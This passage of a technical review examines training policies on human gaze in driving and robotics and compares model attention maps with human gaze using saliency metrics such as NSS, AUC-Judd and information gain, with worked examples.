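Banayeeanzade and colleagues offer a proof that a policy trained this way can ignore misleading cues. Write *s* for the things that should determine the action, *t* for the misleading cues and *g* for gaze. The proof assumes that changing the cues doesn't change where the expert looks:

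P(g | do(s, t)) = P(g | do(s, t′))

The proof also assumes that all the information the policy has about the image can be recovered from the gaze map. The policy then can't respond to the cues. But it would also have no information about what is at the locations marked on the map, so Banayeeanzade and colleagues drop this second assumption in practice. Their network keeps other features, and the proof doesn't rule out that these carry information about the icon.

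In the CARLA driving simulator, GABRIL improved on behavioural cloning's driving score by 8.2% on routes from the training data and 8.5% on new routes, the best result among the methods compared. The score covers collisions and how much of the route the car completes. The policies were tested while controlling the car, but only in simulation and with one trained policy per method.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues do not report training with shuffled gaze or an average gaze map. In the original design by de Haan and colleagues, the icon sits in the lower left corner, so a fixed map that favoured the rest of the screen might suppress it as effectively as recorded gaze does.

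### Attention targets chosen by other models

An automatic method can also choose where a policy should attend. *AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) used the CARLA driving data collected for GABRIL but replaced the gaze with maps made by other models. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a vision-language model, listed objects that might matter, and an object detector found them in each frame. The vision-language model then received a frame and the driver's action, and picked the objects important for that action.

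Gong and colleagues report improvements over behavioural cloning of 104% in CARLA and 50% on a physical robot arm, and better results than methods trained on recorded gaze. If these results hold, the benefit doesn't depend on an eye tracker. But their training penalty also differs from GABRIL's in that it reduces activity outside the important areas without requiring the activity inside them to match the map. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the maps or the penalty led to the better results.

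*FOCUS DRIVE* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2026) presents FocusDrive, a model built on a vision-language model with two billion parameters. One version learned to predict drivers' gaze by training on existing recordings, including DR(eye)VE and BDD-A. On BDD-A, its maps had a correlation of 0.670 with recorded gaze, compared with 0.618 for the best earlier method. For another task, the paper used a different kind of annotation instead of recorded gaze.

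The version that plans a car's path learned from focus points instead of gaze. Risk formulas and Qwen3.7-Plus proposed objects in the training scenes, and one person reviewed them and marked the final locations. These points cover 13.1% of the training scenes. The planner can name an object, refer to its patch of the image, describe what the car should do and then output a path for the next four seconds.

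NAVSIM, the benchmark for this task, scores planned paths on recorded drives for safety, progress and comfort, with 100 as the maximum. The table shows the results before reinforcement learning.

| Reasoning before the path | Score |
|---|---|
| Text only, no focus points | 87.6 |
| Object and coordinates, as text | 88.2 |
| Object and image patch | 88.6 |
| Object and image patch, with practice at locating objects | 88.9 |

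About half of the 1.3-point gain came from adding the focus points as text, and the rest came from the patch references and the practice stage. After reinforcement learning, FocusDrive scored 91.1 and the text-only planner scored 90.2. These gains are not evidence that training a planner on recorded gaze helps.

The plan involves slowing down in 89.2% of the annotated scenes, so the focus points may also teach the planner to associate naming any object with braking. Training with the wrong objects marked in the same scenes would test this, but Liu and colleagues did not report such a control.

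### Robots trained on predicted gaze

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", and outputs a robot's movements. In *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Pani and Yang (2026) trained such models to match their attention weights to gaze maps. Robot datasets rarely include eye tracking, so the maps came from GLC, a network that predicts gaze in first-person video.

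Training penalized the divergence KL(G‖A) between the gaze map G and the attention A from the instruction to each image patch in the final vision-language layer. In LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as moving bowls and opening drawers, the average success rate rose from 82.0% to 90.8%. With OpenVLA, a different robot model, it rose from 68.5% to 74.2%.

In LIBERO-Spatial, one of the four groups of tasks, the robot has to pick up a bowl from ten different places. The success rate rose from 85.9% to 95.5%, but two of the ten places account for about five-sixths of that increase. Success rose from 50% to 100% for a bowl next to the plate but fell from 80% to 73.3% for a bowl in the cabinet drawer.

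Success also rose with the method on three physical robot tasks: from 32% to 44% for placing a cube on a plate, from 64% to 72% for putting a cup in a container, and from 30% to 40% for moving several cups. These are the study's only results from outside a simulator.

Training moved the model's attention toward the predicted gaze. On average, the ten patches that received the most attention contained 19% of the predicted gaze before training and 51% after. Because the training penalty was designed to produce this kind of match, the increase mainly shows that the penalty worked. It doesn't show whether the robot's movements depended more on those patches, or how closely the attention matched real human gaze.

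### Robots trained on recorded gaze

*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used gaze recorded from the people controlling the robot instead of predicted gaze. Twenty operators guided a two-armed ALOHA robot while watching its camera feed on a screen with an eye tracker. They produced 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks.

The operator watched one camera at a time, but the policy receives images from several. To transfer a gaze point to another camera, the researchers calculated where the same physical spot should appear and refined the position by matching image details. In a check of 300 frames, the average error was 1.36 patches. The transfer worked for only 71.0% of images from the right wrist camera and 79.4% from the left. For the rest, the target defaulted to the centre of the image, which biased a good part of the gaze data toward the centre.

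The team tested the policies on 18 tasks with a physical robot, 100 times per task. The average success rate rose from 48.1% to 58.6%, and every task improved, by 3 to 25 percentage points. This is the strongest evidence so far that gaze training can improve robot control in the real world.

In both robot studies, results depended heavily on the weight of the gaze penalty. The table gives average success across LIBERO with predicted gaze and across six physical tasks with recorded gaze.

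| Penalty weight | Predicted gaze, simulator | Recorded gaze, physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.0% | 59.5% |
| 0.001 | 90.8% | 73.5% |
| 0.01 | 82.2% | 58.0% |
| 10 | 41.6% | 38.0% |

The gain disappeared when the weight was ten times larger, and at a weight of 10 the robots did much worse than without gaze. A strong penalty makes the policy copy the gaze map at the expense of learning the task, as expected from the trade-off between the two losses. Neither study tested a weight below 0.001, so the best weight could be even lower.

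Pani and colleagues also compared recorded gaze with other targets on the six physical tasks. The table shows their results alongside those Pani and Yang reported for LIBERO-Spatial.

| Target for the model's attention | LIBERO-Spatial, simulator | Six tasks, physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9% | 59.5% |
| Equal weight everywhere | 57.1% | 49.5% |
| Centre of the image | – | 55.5% |
| DeepGaze, which predicts gaze from a single image | 86.3% | – |
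| GLC, which predicts gaze from video | 95.5% | 67.2% |
| GLC, further trained on human gaze | 94.8% | – |
| Recorded gaze | – | 73.5% |

On the physical robot, predicted gaze raised success by 7.7 points, and recorded gaze added another 6.3. More than half of the gain therefore didn't require recording anyone's eyes. If each target had 100 trials per task, as in the main experiment, chance would produce a difference as large as 6.3 points only about 2% of the time. That estimate leaves out differences between training runs, which could be larger.

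In the simulator, further training on human gaze did not make the predicted maps more useful (94.8% against 95.5%). The people in that experiment watched videos of the robot, whereas the GazeAct operators were controlling it. The operators' gaze may have been more useful because they had to look at what they were about to grasp.

Equal weighting did much worse than no target, so it is not a neutral control. It forces the policy to spread its attention over irrelevant areas. The centre target and DeepGaze are fairer comparisons, and they helped little or not at all. These results count against the explanation that worked for question answering, where random maps gave the same gain as human ones. Gaze taken from other demonstrations of the same task would be a stricter control.

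### Whether the misleading cue lost its influence

No study here shows that a misleading cue stopped affecting a policy. GABRIL comes closest because it tests a known cue, an icon, and gaze training reduced the harm the icon did. But scores still fell by 22% with gaze training, compared with 30% without it, which suggests that the icon still mattered. Gaze training also improved scores when there was no icon, so some of the gain with the icon reflects better play in general.

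Gong and colleagues built the brake-light example into CARLA by drawing icons along the top of the image, with a red circle for braking and arrows for steering. A higher driving score with these icons present could mean that the policy ignores them or that it drives better for other reasons. The icons are also easy targets for this method because they are in a margin, away from the road users and signs that the method's maps usually mark.

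The robot experiments contain no single known cue, but GazeAct includes 50 trials per task with moved objects, changed appearances or new distractors. These changes lowered success by 16.5 points with gaze (66.8% to 50.3%) and by 15.5 points without it (55.8% to 40.3%). The gaze-trained policy was better in both conditions, but it should have lost fewer points than the other policy if gaze had made it less dependent on incidental features of the scene.

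FocusDrive can't settle the question, because the planner's choices in NAVSIM don't change its later inputs. The planner also receives the car's current speed and acceleration, from which a policy can learn to stay stopped, and marking important objects in the image doesn't remove that cue. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for GABRIL, which they did not design to prevent a policy from copying its own earlier actions.

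The direct test of whether a trained policy relies on a cue is to change only that cue in a fixed scene and see whether the policy's action changes. De Haan and colleagues describe the same intervention for a human driver, whose braking would not change if someone else switched the brake light on or off. Banayeeanzade and colleagues could have run this test by changing the icon on a saved game frame, but they report only game scores.

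## Measuring agreement between a model's map and human gaze

Agreement with human gaze can reveal more about a model that never trained on gaze than about one that did. Measuring it takes five steps:

1. Choose the model map, such as a Grad-CAM heatmap or the attention weights of one head.
2. Put the model map and the gaze map on the same grid, with the same cropping and a comparable blur.
3. Choose a score for how well the two maps agree.
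4. Score a floor, which is a map that ignores the image, and a ceiling, which is other people's gaze.
5. Choose adjustable settings, such as the head or the width of the blur, on one set of images and report the score on another.

### Six scores

In the table, P is the model map and Q is the gaze map, and each sums to one. There are N fixations, and fixation i lands at location fᵢ.

| Score | Definition | What improves it |
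|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Pearson correlation between P and Q | The same pattern of high and low values; missed places and extra places count equally |
| Normalized scanpath saliency (NSS) | Rescale P to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then average its values at the fixations | High values at fixations and low values elsewhere |
| AUC-Judd | Probability that P is higher at a random fixation than at a random unfixated place | The right order; the size of the differences doesn't matter |
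| KL divergence | Σ Q log(Q/P), where lower is better | Some weight on every place people looked |
| Top-k overlap | Share of the k highest patches in P that are also among the k highest in Q | The right peaks; the rest of the map doesn't matter |
| Information gain | (1/N) Σ log₂[P(fᵢ) / B(fᵢ)] | More probability at the fixations than a baseline map B gives them |

Information gain has the most concrete unit, bits per fixation. According to *Deep Gaze I* (2014), a gain of one bit per fixation means that the model could encode each fixation with one bit less than the baseline needs. The baseline can be a uniform map, but *DeepGaze IIE* (2021) uses centre bias, people's tendency to look near the middle of an image.

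The choice of baseline can decide the verdict. Suppose an image has four patches, numbered outwards from the middle, and a person fixates patch 1 twice and patch 2 once. The model map is (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). A uniform map gives every patch 0.25, so the model's gain over it is

[2 · log₂(0.4/0.25) + log₂(0.3/0.25)] / 3 ≈ 0.54 bits per fixation.

Now suppose that people's average gaze on other images gives the centre-bias map (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1). This map's gain over the uniform map is log₂(0.4/0.25), or about 0.68 bits. The model predicts gaze better than chance but worse than the centre-bias map, which ignores the image. Its gain over the centre-bias map is −0.14 bits.

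The other scores don't all agree with this verdict. The table uses the unblurred gaze map (0.67, 0.33, 0, 0).

| Score | Model map | Centre-bias map | Better map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.94 | 0.90 | Model |
| NSS | 1.04 | 1.00 | Model |
| AUC-Judd | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie |
| Top-2 overlap | 100% | 100% | Tie |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.38 | 0.28 | Centre bias |
| Information gain over uniform (bits) | 0.54 | 0.68 | Centre bias |

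The model scores better than the centre-bias map on correlation and NSS because its map, like the gaze map, is higher at patch 1 than at patch 2. The centre-bias map scores better on KL divergence and information gain because both maps give patch 1 the same weight, but the centre-bias map gives patch 2 more.

Four of the scores also don't measure how strongly a map favours one place over another. The nearly uniform map (0.2503, 0.2501, 0.2499, 0.2497) has exactly the same correlation, NSS, AUC-Judd and top-2 overlap as the model map. Its information gain is only about 0.001 bits.

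Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017), in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, showed that such conflicts would remain even if someone knew the true probability of a fixation at every point. They invented a fixation distribution, sampled 1,000 sets of 100 fixations from it and scored several maps derived from it. The distribution itself was best for NSS and information gain, while a blurred version was best for correlation and KL divergence, because those two scores use a blurred gaze map. They recommended that each model predict fixation probabilities, from which a benchmark can derive the right map for each score.

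An auditor usually has attention weights or a heatmap, neither of which predicts fixation probabilities. For such maps, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, recommend correlation or NSS. They reserve KL divergence and information gain for maps meant as probabilities, because both metrics heavily penalize values close to zero where people looked. When they set a random quarter of a perfect map's above-average pixels to zero, correlation fell from 1.00 to 0.85, but information gain fell from 2.50 bits to −1.78, worse than a uniform map. As in training, blurring the map or adding a small constant reduces the problem.

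### The floor and the ceiling

Bylinskii and colleagues also measured how well several simple maps score on MIT300, a set of 300 photographs that 39 people viewed for two seconds each. They estimated the highest achievable score by predicting one group's gaze from another's and extrapolating to an unlimited number of people.

| Map | Correlation | NSS | AUC-Judd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
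| Gaze on another image | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Centre bias | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| One person's gaze on the same image | 0.53 | 1.65 | 0.80 |
| Unlimited number of people (estimate) | 1.00 | 3.29 | 0.92 |

On these photographs, a centre-bias map scores an AUC-Judd of 0.78 without using any information about the image, and the most a model could be expected to reach is 0.92. Calling 0.78 "well above chance" would therefore be accurate but misleading. A variant called shuffled AUC takes its comparison locations from fixations on other images, which lowers the centre-bias map's score to about 0.5. It also lowers the score of a model that correctly predicts people's tendency to look near the middle, so it is a poor choice for models that include centre bias.

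*DeepGaze II* (2016) expresses a model's information gain over centre bias (the floor) as a percentage of the gain from using other people's gaze (the ceiling). The DeepGaze II network, which was trained to predict fixations, scored 87%, compared with 56% for its predecessor.

In the four-patch example, suppose other viewers' gaze gives the map (0.6, 0.3, 0.05, 0.05), which gains 0.93 bits over the uniform map and 0.25 bits over centre bias. Using this map as the ceiling, the model reaches 58% of the ceiling if the floor is uniform and −55% if the floor is centre bias. Sarch and colleagues used a uniform floor to measure how well their models' reasoning matched human fixations, so centre bias may account for some of the 1.15 bits their gaze-trained model reached.

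The ceiling also depends on how many people's gaze data is used to compute it. One person's few fixations are a noisy predictor of where the next person will look, and the average of many people's fixations is usually much better. A good model can therefore exceed a ceiling computed by comparing individuals.

### Captioning models and the middle of the photograph

*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more careful audits. The researchers recorded the gaze of 49 people viewing 200 photographs, each showing at least one person. Of the participants, 22 described the scene (the Describe task), and the other 27 chose a person in the photograph and said what that person was paying attention to (the Social task).

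The researchers then trained four small models to write captions for the same tasks. Each combined one of two image encoders, a convolutional network (CNN) or a vision transformer (ViT), with one of two text generators, a transformer or an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time. The researchers compared the text generator's attention weights with each participant's gaze map using Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, not values. The ceiling was the average correlation between pairs of participants, 0.248 in the Describe task and 0.272 in the Social task.

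They scored several simple maps and two much larger vision-language models, Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B, in the same way. They also recalculated every score, and the ceiling, after statistically removing whatever the centre-bias map could explain. The table gives scores as percentages of the ceiling.

| Map | Describe | Describe, centre bias removed | Social | Social, centre bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
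| CNN and LSTM | 89% | 54% | 89% | 68% |
| ViT and LSTM | 83% | 63% | 81% | 66% |
| CNN and transformer | 61% | 48% | 74% | 54% |
| ViT and transformer | 48% | 36% | 57% | 52% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 94% | 89% | 86% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66% | 32% | 76% | 54% |
| Centre bias | 94% | −3% | 74% | −2% |
| Places that stand out visually (GBVS) | 92% | 21% | 76% | 20% |
| Edges | 80% | 66% | 67% | 53% |
| Outlines of people | 80% | 72% | 98% | 92% |

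In the Describe task, average gaze on the other 199 photographs matched people better than any of the four trained models did. In the Social task, annotators' hand-drawn outlines of the people in the photograph matched best. A simple rule can therefore reach a high percentage of the ceiling.

Removing centre bias changed the models' ranking. In the Describe task, the CNN with an LSTM ranked first among the four trained models before the correction, but below the ViT with an LSTM after it. GBVS, a formula that marks places unlike the rest of the image, fell from 92% to 21% because its maps were nearly identical to the centre-bias map. All four trained models still agreed with people better than chance, so their attention carries some information about the particular photograph.

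In the Describe task, a map of edges, where brightness changes sharply, carried more of this information than any of the four trained models. Christian and colleagues blurred most of the simple maps by the amount that worked best but left the models' maps unblurred. In a separate test, blurring raised the four models' uncorrected scores by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points, so the edge map's three-point lead over the ViT with an LSTM may come from the blur. Molmo did much better than the edge map in both tasks.

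Rank correlation also does not show a large difference between the LSTM models and people. These models spread their attention almost evenly over all 196 patches, like the nearly uniform map in the four-patch example, while people's gaze was about as concentrated as if it had covered only 18 to 26. The transformer models were closer to people in concentration, with the equivalent of 91 to 148 patches, but did worse at matching where people looked. Christian and colleagues suggest that diffuse maps may score well because they cover places that people looked at while exploring the scene.

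### A model's predictions of where people look

In some audits, researchers ask the model itself for a map. Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, recorded the gaze of ten students as they viewed 33 scenes, such as streets and corridors, for ten seconds each. They then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to act as an expert on visual saliency and list 20 to 25 points where people would look. They told it to prioritize things such as faces, vehicles, hazards and text, and to apply a "mild centre bias".

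The maps show where GPT-4o predicted people would look, based on instructions about what attracts attention. They don't come from the model's attention weights, and they can't show which parts of a scene it would use to judge danger. The paper calls them "risk heatmaps", but the scenes had no hazard labels to check them against. The students weren't looking for hazards, because they expected to be asked which pictures they liked most and least.

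GPT-4o's maps had an average correlation of 0.515 with the students' gaze, an NSS of 0.988 and an AUC-Judd of 0.806. Wang and Vallejo compare these scores with chance, which is 0.5 for AUC-Judd and 0 for NSS. They report no centre-bias map and no ceiling from their own participants.

On MIT300, centre bias alone reached an AUC-Judd of 0.78 and an NSS of 0.92, close to GPT-4o's scores. Wang and Vallejo used different images and viewing times from MIT300 and counted a pixel as fixated if the averaged gaze map exceeded a threshold, so the MIT300 figures can't replace the missing baseline. GPT-4o's correlation exceeded the MIT300 figure for centre bias (0.38) by a wider margin, but correlation is sensitive to blur, and Wang and Vallejo blurred the model's points twice as widely as the human gaze. Their recordings could supply both missing comparisons. For each scene, average gaze on the other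 32 would give a floor, and predicting five students' gaze from that of the other five would give a ceiling.

Wang and Vallejo ran the same prompt on three other models. Gemini Pro did best on correlation (0.571), NSS (1.131) and AUC-Judd (0.840), but GPT-4o did better on KL divergence (1.77 against 2.75). Wang and Vallejo conclude that Gemini Pro finds the places people look but distributes its weight less like people do. Another possibility is that Gemini Pro's points left more of the image at zero, which KL divergence penalizes heavily even if few people looked there. Adding the same small constant to every map, large enough to reduce this penalty, would help separate the two explanations.

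### Heatmaps and radiologists' outlines

In radiology, researchers have more often compared model maps with outlines of the abnormality than with gaze. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven attribution methods on 668 chest X-rays covering ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. A separate group of radiologists drew a second set, and its agreement with the first served as a human ceiling.

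Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference outlines was about a quarter lower than the second group's. Its hit rate, which is how often the map's highest point fell inside the outline, was 29% lower. The maps did worst on small findings and complicated shapes, perhaps partly because Grad-CAM produced a 14-by-14 grid that was stretched over an image about 2,000 pixels wide. Maps could be poor even when the networks diagnosed accurately. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the networks had an AUC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's hit rate was only 0.357.

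Saporta and colleagues point out that a low score can occur either because the map correctly shows that the network relies on the wrong evidence, or because the network relies on the right evidence but the map misplaces it. The score is the same in both cases, so an auditor could reject a sound network because of a bad map.

A later comparison on the same X-rays shows how much the result depends on the map. In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) built a network that divides an X-ray into 64 patches, scores each one separately and averages the scores, so the patch scores themselves serve as the map. They compared it with EfficientNetV2-S, a standard network that processes the whole image, and used three attribution methods to produce that network's maps. The two networks diagnosed the ten findings almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.907 and 0.908.

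Averaged over the findings, the hit rate was 0.485 for MedicalPatchNet's patch scores, 0.376 for Grad-CAM and 0.814 for a radiologist. But the results for enlarged hearts support either network, depending on the maps:

| Network | Map | Hit rate for enlarged hearts |
|---|---|---|
| MedicalPatchNet | Patch scores | 26.9% |
| MedicalPatchNet | Patch scores multiplied by the predicted probability | 46.4% |
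| EfficientNetV2-S | Grad-CAM | 37.6% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | Grad-CAM++ | 24.6% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | Eigen-CAM | 21.7% |

An auditor who compared the plain patch scores with Grad-CAM would conclude that EfficientNetV2-S is better at finding enlarged hearts. Using Eigen-CAM instead of Grad-CAM would reverse that conclusion, even though neither network had changed. Eigen-CAM is a particularly weak choice for this purpose because it produces the same map whichever finding the auditor asks about.

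Changing which findings were counted also reversed the overall ranking. When Wienholt and colleagues counted only findings the network had correctly reported, Grad-CAM++ had the highest average overlap, at 0.238 against 0.168 for MedicalPatchNet's better map. When they also included false alarms and missed findings, MedicalPatchNet led by 0.069 to 0.054.

Large vision-language models have far more maps to choose from. Molmo has 784 attention heads, and Christian and colleagues reported the one whose map best matched human gaze in each task. They chose the head on some photographs and tested it on others. They estimated that using the same photographs for both would have raised the correlation by no more than 0.003. Their result is therefore a fair estimate of that head's agreement with human gaze on similar photographs. It doesn't show that the other 783 heads match human gaze, or that Molmo's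 answers depend on the chosen one. An auditor with no independent reason to prefer one head should report the range across heads as well as the best score.

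## Where people and models look at different things

In 2016, many networks that answered questions about photographs computed attention weights over the image, but it was unclear whether the weights fell where people would look. *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) made the first large comparison, using mouse movements instead of an eye tracker. About 800 online workers saw a blurred photograph, a question and its answer. They rubbed the mouse over the image to sharpen it, revealing only what someone else would need to answer the question. An earlier version hid the answer, but people who had to count players sometimes stopped at two and missed the third.

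The resulting dataset, VQA-HAT, covers about 60,000 questions. Other people answered 78.7% of the questions correctly from the partly sharpened images and 80.0% from the originals, so the sharpened areas contained most of the necessary evidence. The table shows the rank correlation between several maps and the human ones. For the last column, Das and colleagues kept only the human maps that had no positive correlation with a map of the image's centre.

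| Map | All human maps | Human maps away from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked Attention Network | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Hierarchical Co-Attention Network, best map | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Judd, which predicts gaze without a question | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Centre of the image | 0.458 | – |
| Another person | 0.623 | – |

The two question-answering networks matched people less well than a map of the centre did. The Judd map's drop below zero in the last column means little, because that column excludes human maps that resembled a centre map, and the Judd map was nearly a centre map itself (a correlation of 0.877). The networks' low scores in that column are more informative, because they show that the networks' attention hardly followed people's when the evidence was away from the centre.

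Vision-language models from 2024 also did poorly. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models See Like Humans?* (Lin, Ye and Lau, 2024) tested 13 of them on questions such as which object in a photograph stands out most. The best model gave the human answer 41% of the time, compared with 74% for people and 28% for guessing. The models also had to produce scanpaths for people viewing a photograph freely. Only one model scored higher for position than a person's scanpath from a different photograph, which scored 0.830.

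### Accuracy and likeness to people

It is unclear whether models look more like people as they become more accurate. Das and colleagues noticed that the more accurate of their two networks matched people slightly better, but two networks are too few to show a trend. In *VQA-MHUG* (2021), Sood, Kögel and colleagues tracked the eyes of 49 people as they read questions and viewed photographs. All five networks they tested tended to answer better when their attention to the question's words was closer to people's.

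Image classifiers showed the opposite trend. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared 84 networks with records of which image features people use to recognize objects, and found that the more accurate networks matched people less. They then trained networks to match the human records as well as the labels, which improved both the match and the accuracy.

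*EVA* (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) calls the loss an "alignment tax" and introduces a network to study it. The network classifies an image from a few glimpses, each with a sharp centre and a coarse surround. It trains on labels alone and receives a reward for a correct answer, so it has to learn where to look next. A convolutional network processes the sharp centre of each glimpse. A second component makes the next glimpse more variable when the network's recent errors change, and a gate controls how much each glimpse affects the classification.

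The table shows results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs for which human gaze data is available. The gaze score combines several measures and subtracts the score a model would get by always looking at the centre.

| Version | Accuracy | Gaze score |
|---|---|---|
| Full EVA | 79.8% | 0.064 |
| Convolutional network only | 70.0% | −0.023 |
| No convolutional network | 62.4% | 0.057 |
| No gate | 79.0% | 0.026 |
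| EVA-Mobile, with a pretrained convolutional network | 76.1% | 0.080 |

Pan and colleagues conclude that the convolutional network raises accuracy but makes the scanpaths less human-like. Used alone, it produced the worst gaze score. But adding it to the other two components raised accuracy by 17 points and slightly raised the gaze score, although four separate scanpath measures became slightly worse. The results are stronger evidence that the gate makes scanpaths more human-like without lowering accuracy.

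EVA's scanpaths were also much less human-like on COCO-Search18, where people had searched for objects. EVA-Mobile had an NSS of 0.31, compared with 1.96 for a network trained to predict gaze. Part of this gap comes from the difference in task, because EVA was trained to classify photographs rather than search them.

### Answers, attention and errors in visual search

Some recent vision-language models can predict where people look without training on gaze, and their predictions change with the task. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it on 4,887 photographs from COCO-Search18. Ten people had searched these photographs, and another ten had studied them for a memory test. The models received similar instructions and listed the places they would examine.

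Zhang compared these answers, and the models' attention weights, with people's fixations. The table gives average correlations, with two earlier gaze predictors for comparison.

| Map | Search, object present | Search, object absent | Memory task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, answers | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Qwen, attention weights | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.41–0.42 |
| Gemma, answers | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.42–0.43 |
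| Gemma, attention weights | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| DeepGaze II | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Network trained on gaze from these photographs | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

The results for absent objects are the most informative. When the object was present, a model could score well just by finding it, because the model was instructed to point to it and people looked at it too. When a bottle was absent, the model had to predict where one would usually stand. Qwen's search answers for these photographs correlated at 0.45 with the gaze of people searching and only 0.19 with the gaze of people memorizing the scene. Zhang reports no human ceiling or score for a centre map, which might have scored fairly well because people looked near the middle in both tasks.

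The attention weights matched people less well than the answers did, even though Zhang had used 54 other photographs to choose the layers that matched gaze best. This doesn't prove that the models' answers misreport their attention, because the weights came from a single word of the instructions, such as the name of the object, and a different word or layer could give another map.

The models also seem to identify where a person would look for a bottle without searching those places in turn. Qwen's written reasoning often stated that the object was absent before listing places where it might have been. In search tasks, the order of the models' points matched the order of people's fixations hardly better than a shuffled order did.

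Different parts of one network can also give opposite results. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), people and 17 models worked with sequences of symbols such as ABCDDCB, where the next symbol is A. In all 17 models, one family of attention heads matched people's gaze and another correlated negatively with it. The paper's conclusion, stated in its title, is that the human-like heads are "not the ones that compute". In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau found that a small set of heads tracks the part of an image that a model is describing. Averaging over all heads could hide such a set.

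People and models can also do badly on the same searches but fail in different ways. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, asked 1,250 people and three small Google models whether an image contained a plain yellow square or cube. The 6,300 images each contained 4 to 256 shapes. When only the target was yellow, people and models found it easily, regardless of the number of other shapes. When the other shapes shared its colour or form, both made more errors as the number of shapes grew. Across 18 kinds of search, the error rates of people and models had a rank correlation of 0.82.

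Whether the target was present affected people's and models' errors differently. When it was absent, people made fewer errors and, except in the easiest searches, took longer. The models tended to settle on one answer. When the other shapes were textured yellow squares, the models almost never reported a target that wasn't there, but they missed about half of the targets in the largest displays. In one search with several kinds of distractor, they defaulted to "present" instead.

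Pooling the trials with and without a target hides this, because a model that always answers "absent" is wrong exactly half the time, which looks like a high error rate on a hard search. The high correlation shows that similar images were difficult for people and models, not that they searched in similar ways. The study did not record gaze, and its models date from August 2025 or earlier. *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025) found a more specific similarity, in that GPT-4o, like people, was best at finding objects lit from below, an unusual direction for light.

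### Viewing time and the question

Any comparison between people and models depends on what the people could see and when they learned the question. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by collecting 35,136 answers from 153 people to 960 questions about images and testing 20 models on the same questions. The image appeared either for 80 milliseconds, too short for an eye movement, or until the person chose to continue. People read the question either before or after seeing the image.

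| Viewing condition | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds, question afterwards | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds, question first | 68.7% |
| Unlimited time, question afterwards | 75.8% |
| Unlimited time, question first | 81.0% |

Thirteen of the 20 models beat people in the first condition, but only six did in the last. Knowing the question helped people by 5.2 points when they had time to move their eyes and by 1.8 when they didn't, as expected if people use the question to decide where to look. Gaze recorded before people know the question is therefore a poor standard for a model that already has it.

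The models also made different mistakes from people. Kang and colleagues compared each model's pattern of right and wrong answers with that of the majority of people in each condition. The best agreement was about 0.4 on Cohen's kappa, compared with 0.63 between one person and the rest when people had read the question first and had unlimited time. Telling a model to answer as a person would after a brief glimpse did not bring its answers closer to those of people who had only glimpsed the image. Qwen and Gemma could predict where people look, but this doesn't imply that they can predict what people miss.

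Twenty of the participants came to the laboratory, where a webcam recorded their gaze. People who knew the question focused on the relevant areas, as did the attribution maps of models that process the image and question together. Kang and colleagues call the webcam data "coarse and preliminary".

In radiology, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) compared expert gaze with attribution maps in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods for chest x-rays*. They used recordings from five radiologists and scores that discount the places radiologists look on any X-ray. On one of these scores, Grad-CAM matched a radiologist's gaze about as well as another radiologist's gaze did. But the comparison did not treat each radiological finding separately, so a network could match the overall gaze pattern and still use the wrong part of the lung for a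 particular diagnosis.

### Human-like fixations from a human-like eye

People move their eyes because they see sharply only at the centre of vision, whereas most models receive the whole image at the same resolution. In *Why We Look Where We Look*, Murlidaran, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model with the same limit would look where people look. They blurred each image more with distance from the current fixation, and a small vision-language model described what remained visible. A second network chose the next fixation and earned a higher reward when the description was closer to one written from the sharp image. This network made four fixations per image after a fixed starting point and was not trained on human gaze data.

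To set the amount of blur, the team had 20 people describe images after two or four fixations. The team then adjusted the blur until the model, following the same fixations, described the images as accurately as people did. Finally, it compared the trained model's choices with the gaze of 50 other people who viewed 147 images without a task.

The model developed several human gaze patterns. It looked first near the centre, and then often at people, text and objects that someone was holding or looking at. Versions rewarded for finding the smallest object or naming the type of scene matched people less well. Versions with much weaker or much stronger blur also matched people less well, and looked less at text and objects. The tendency to look at the centre also weakened when the blur was very weak, perhaps because a central fixation is most useful when the edges are hard to see.

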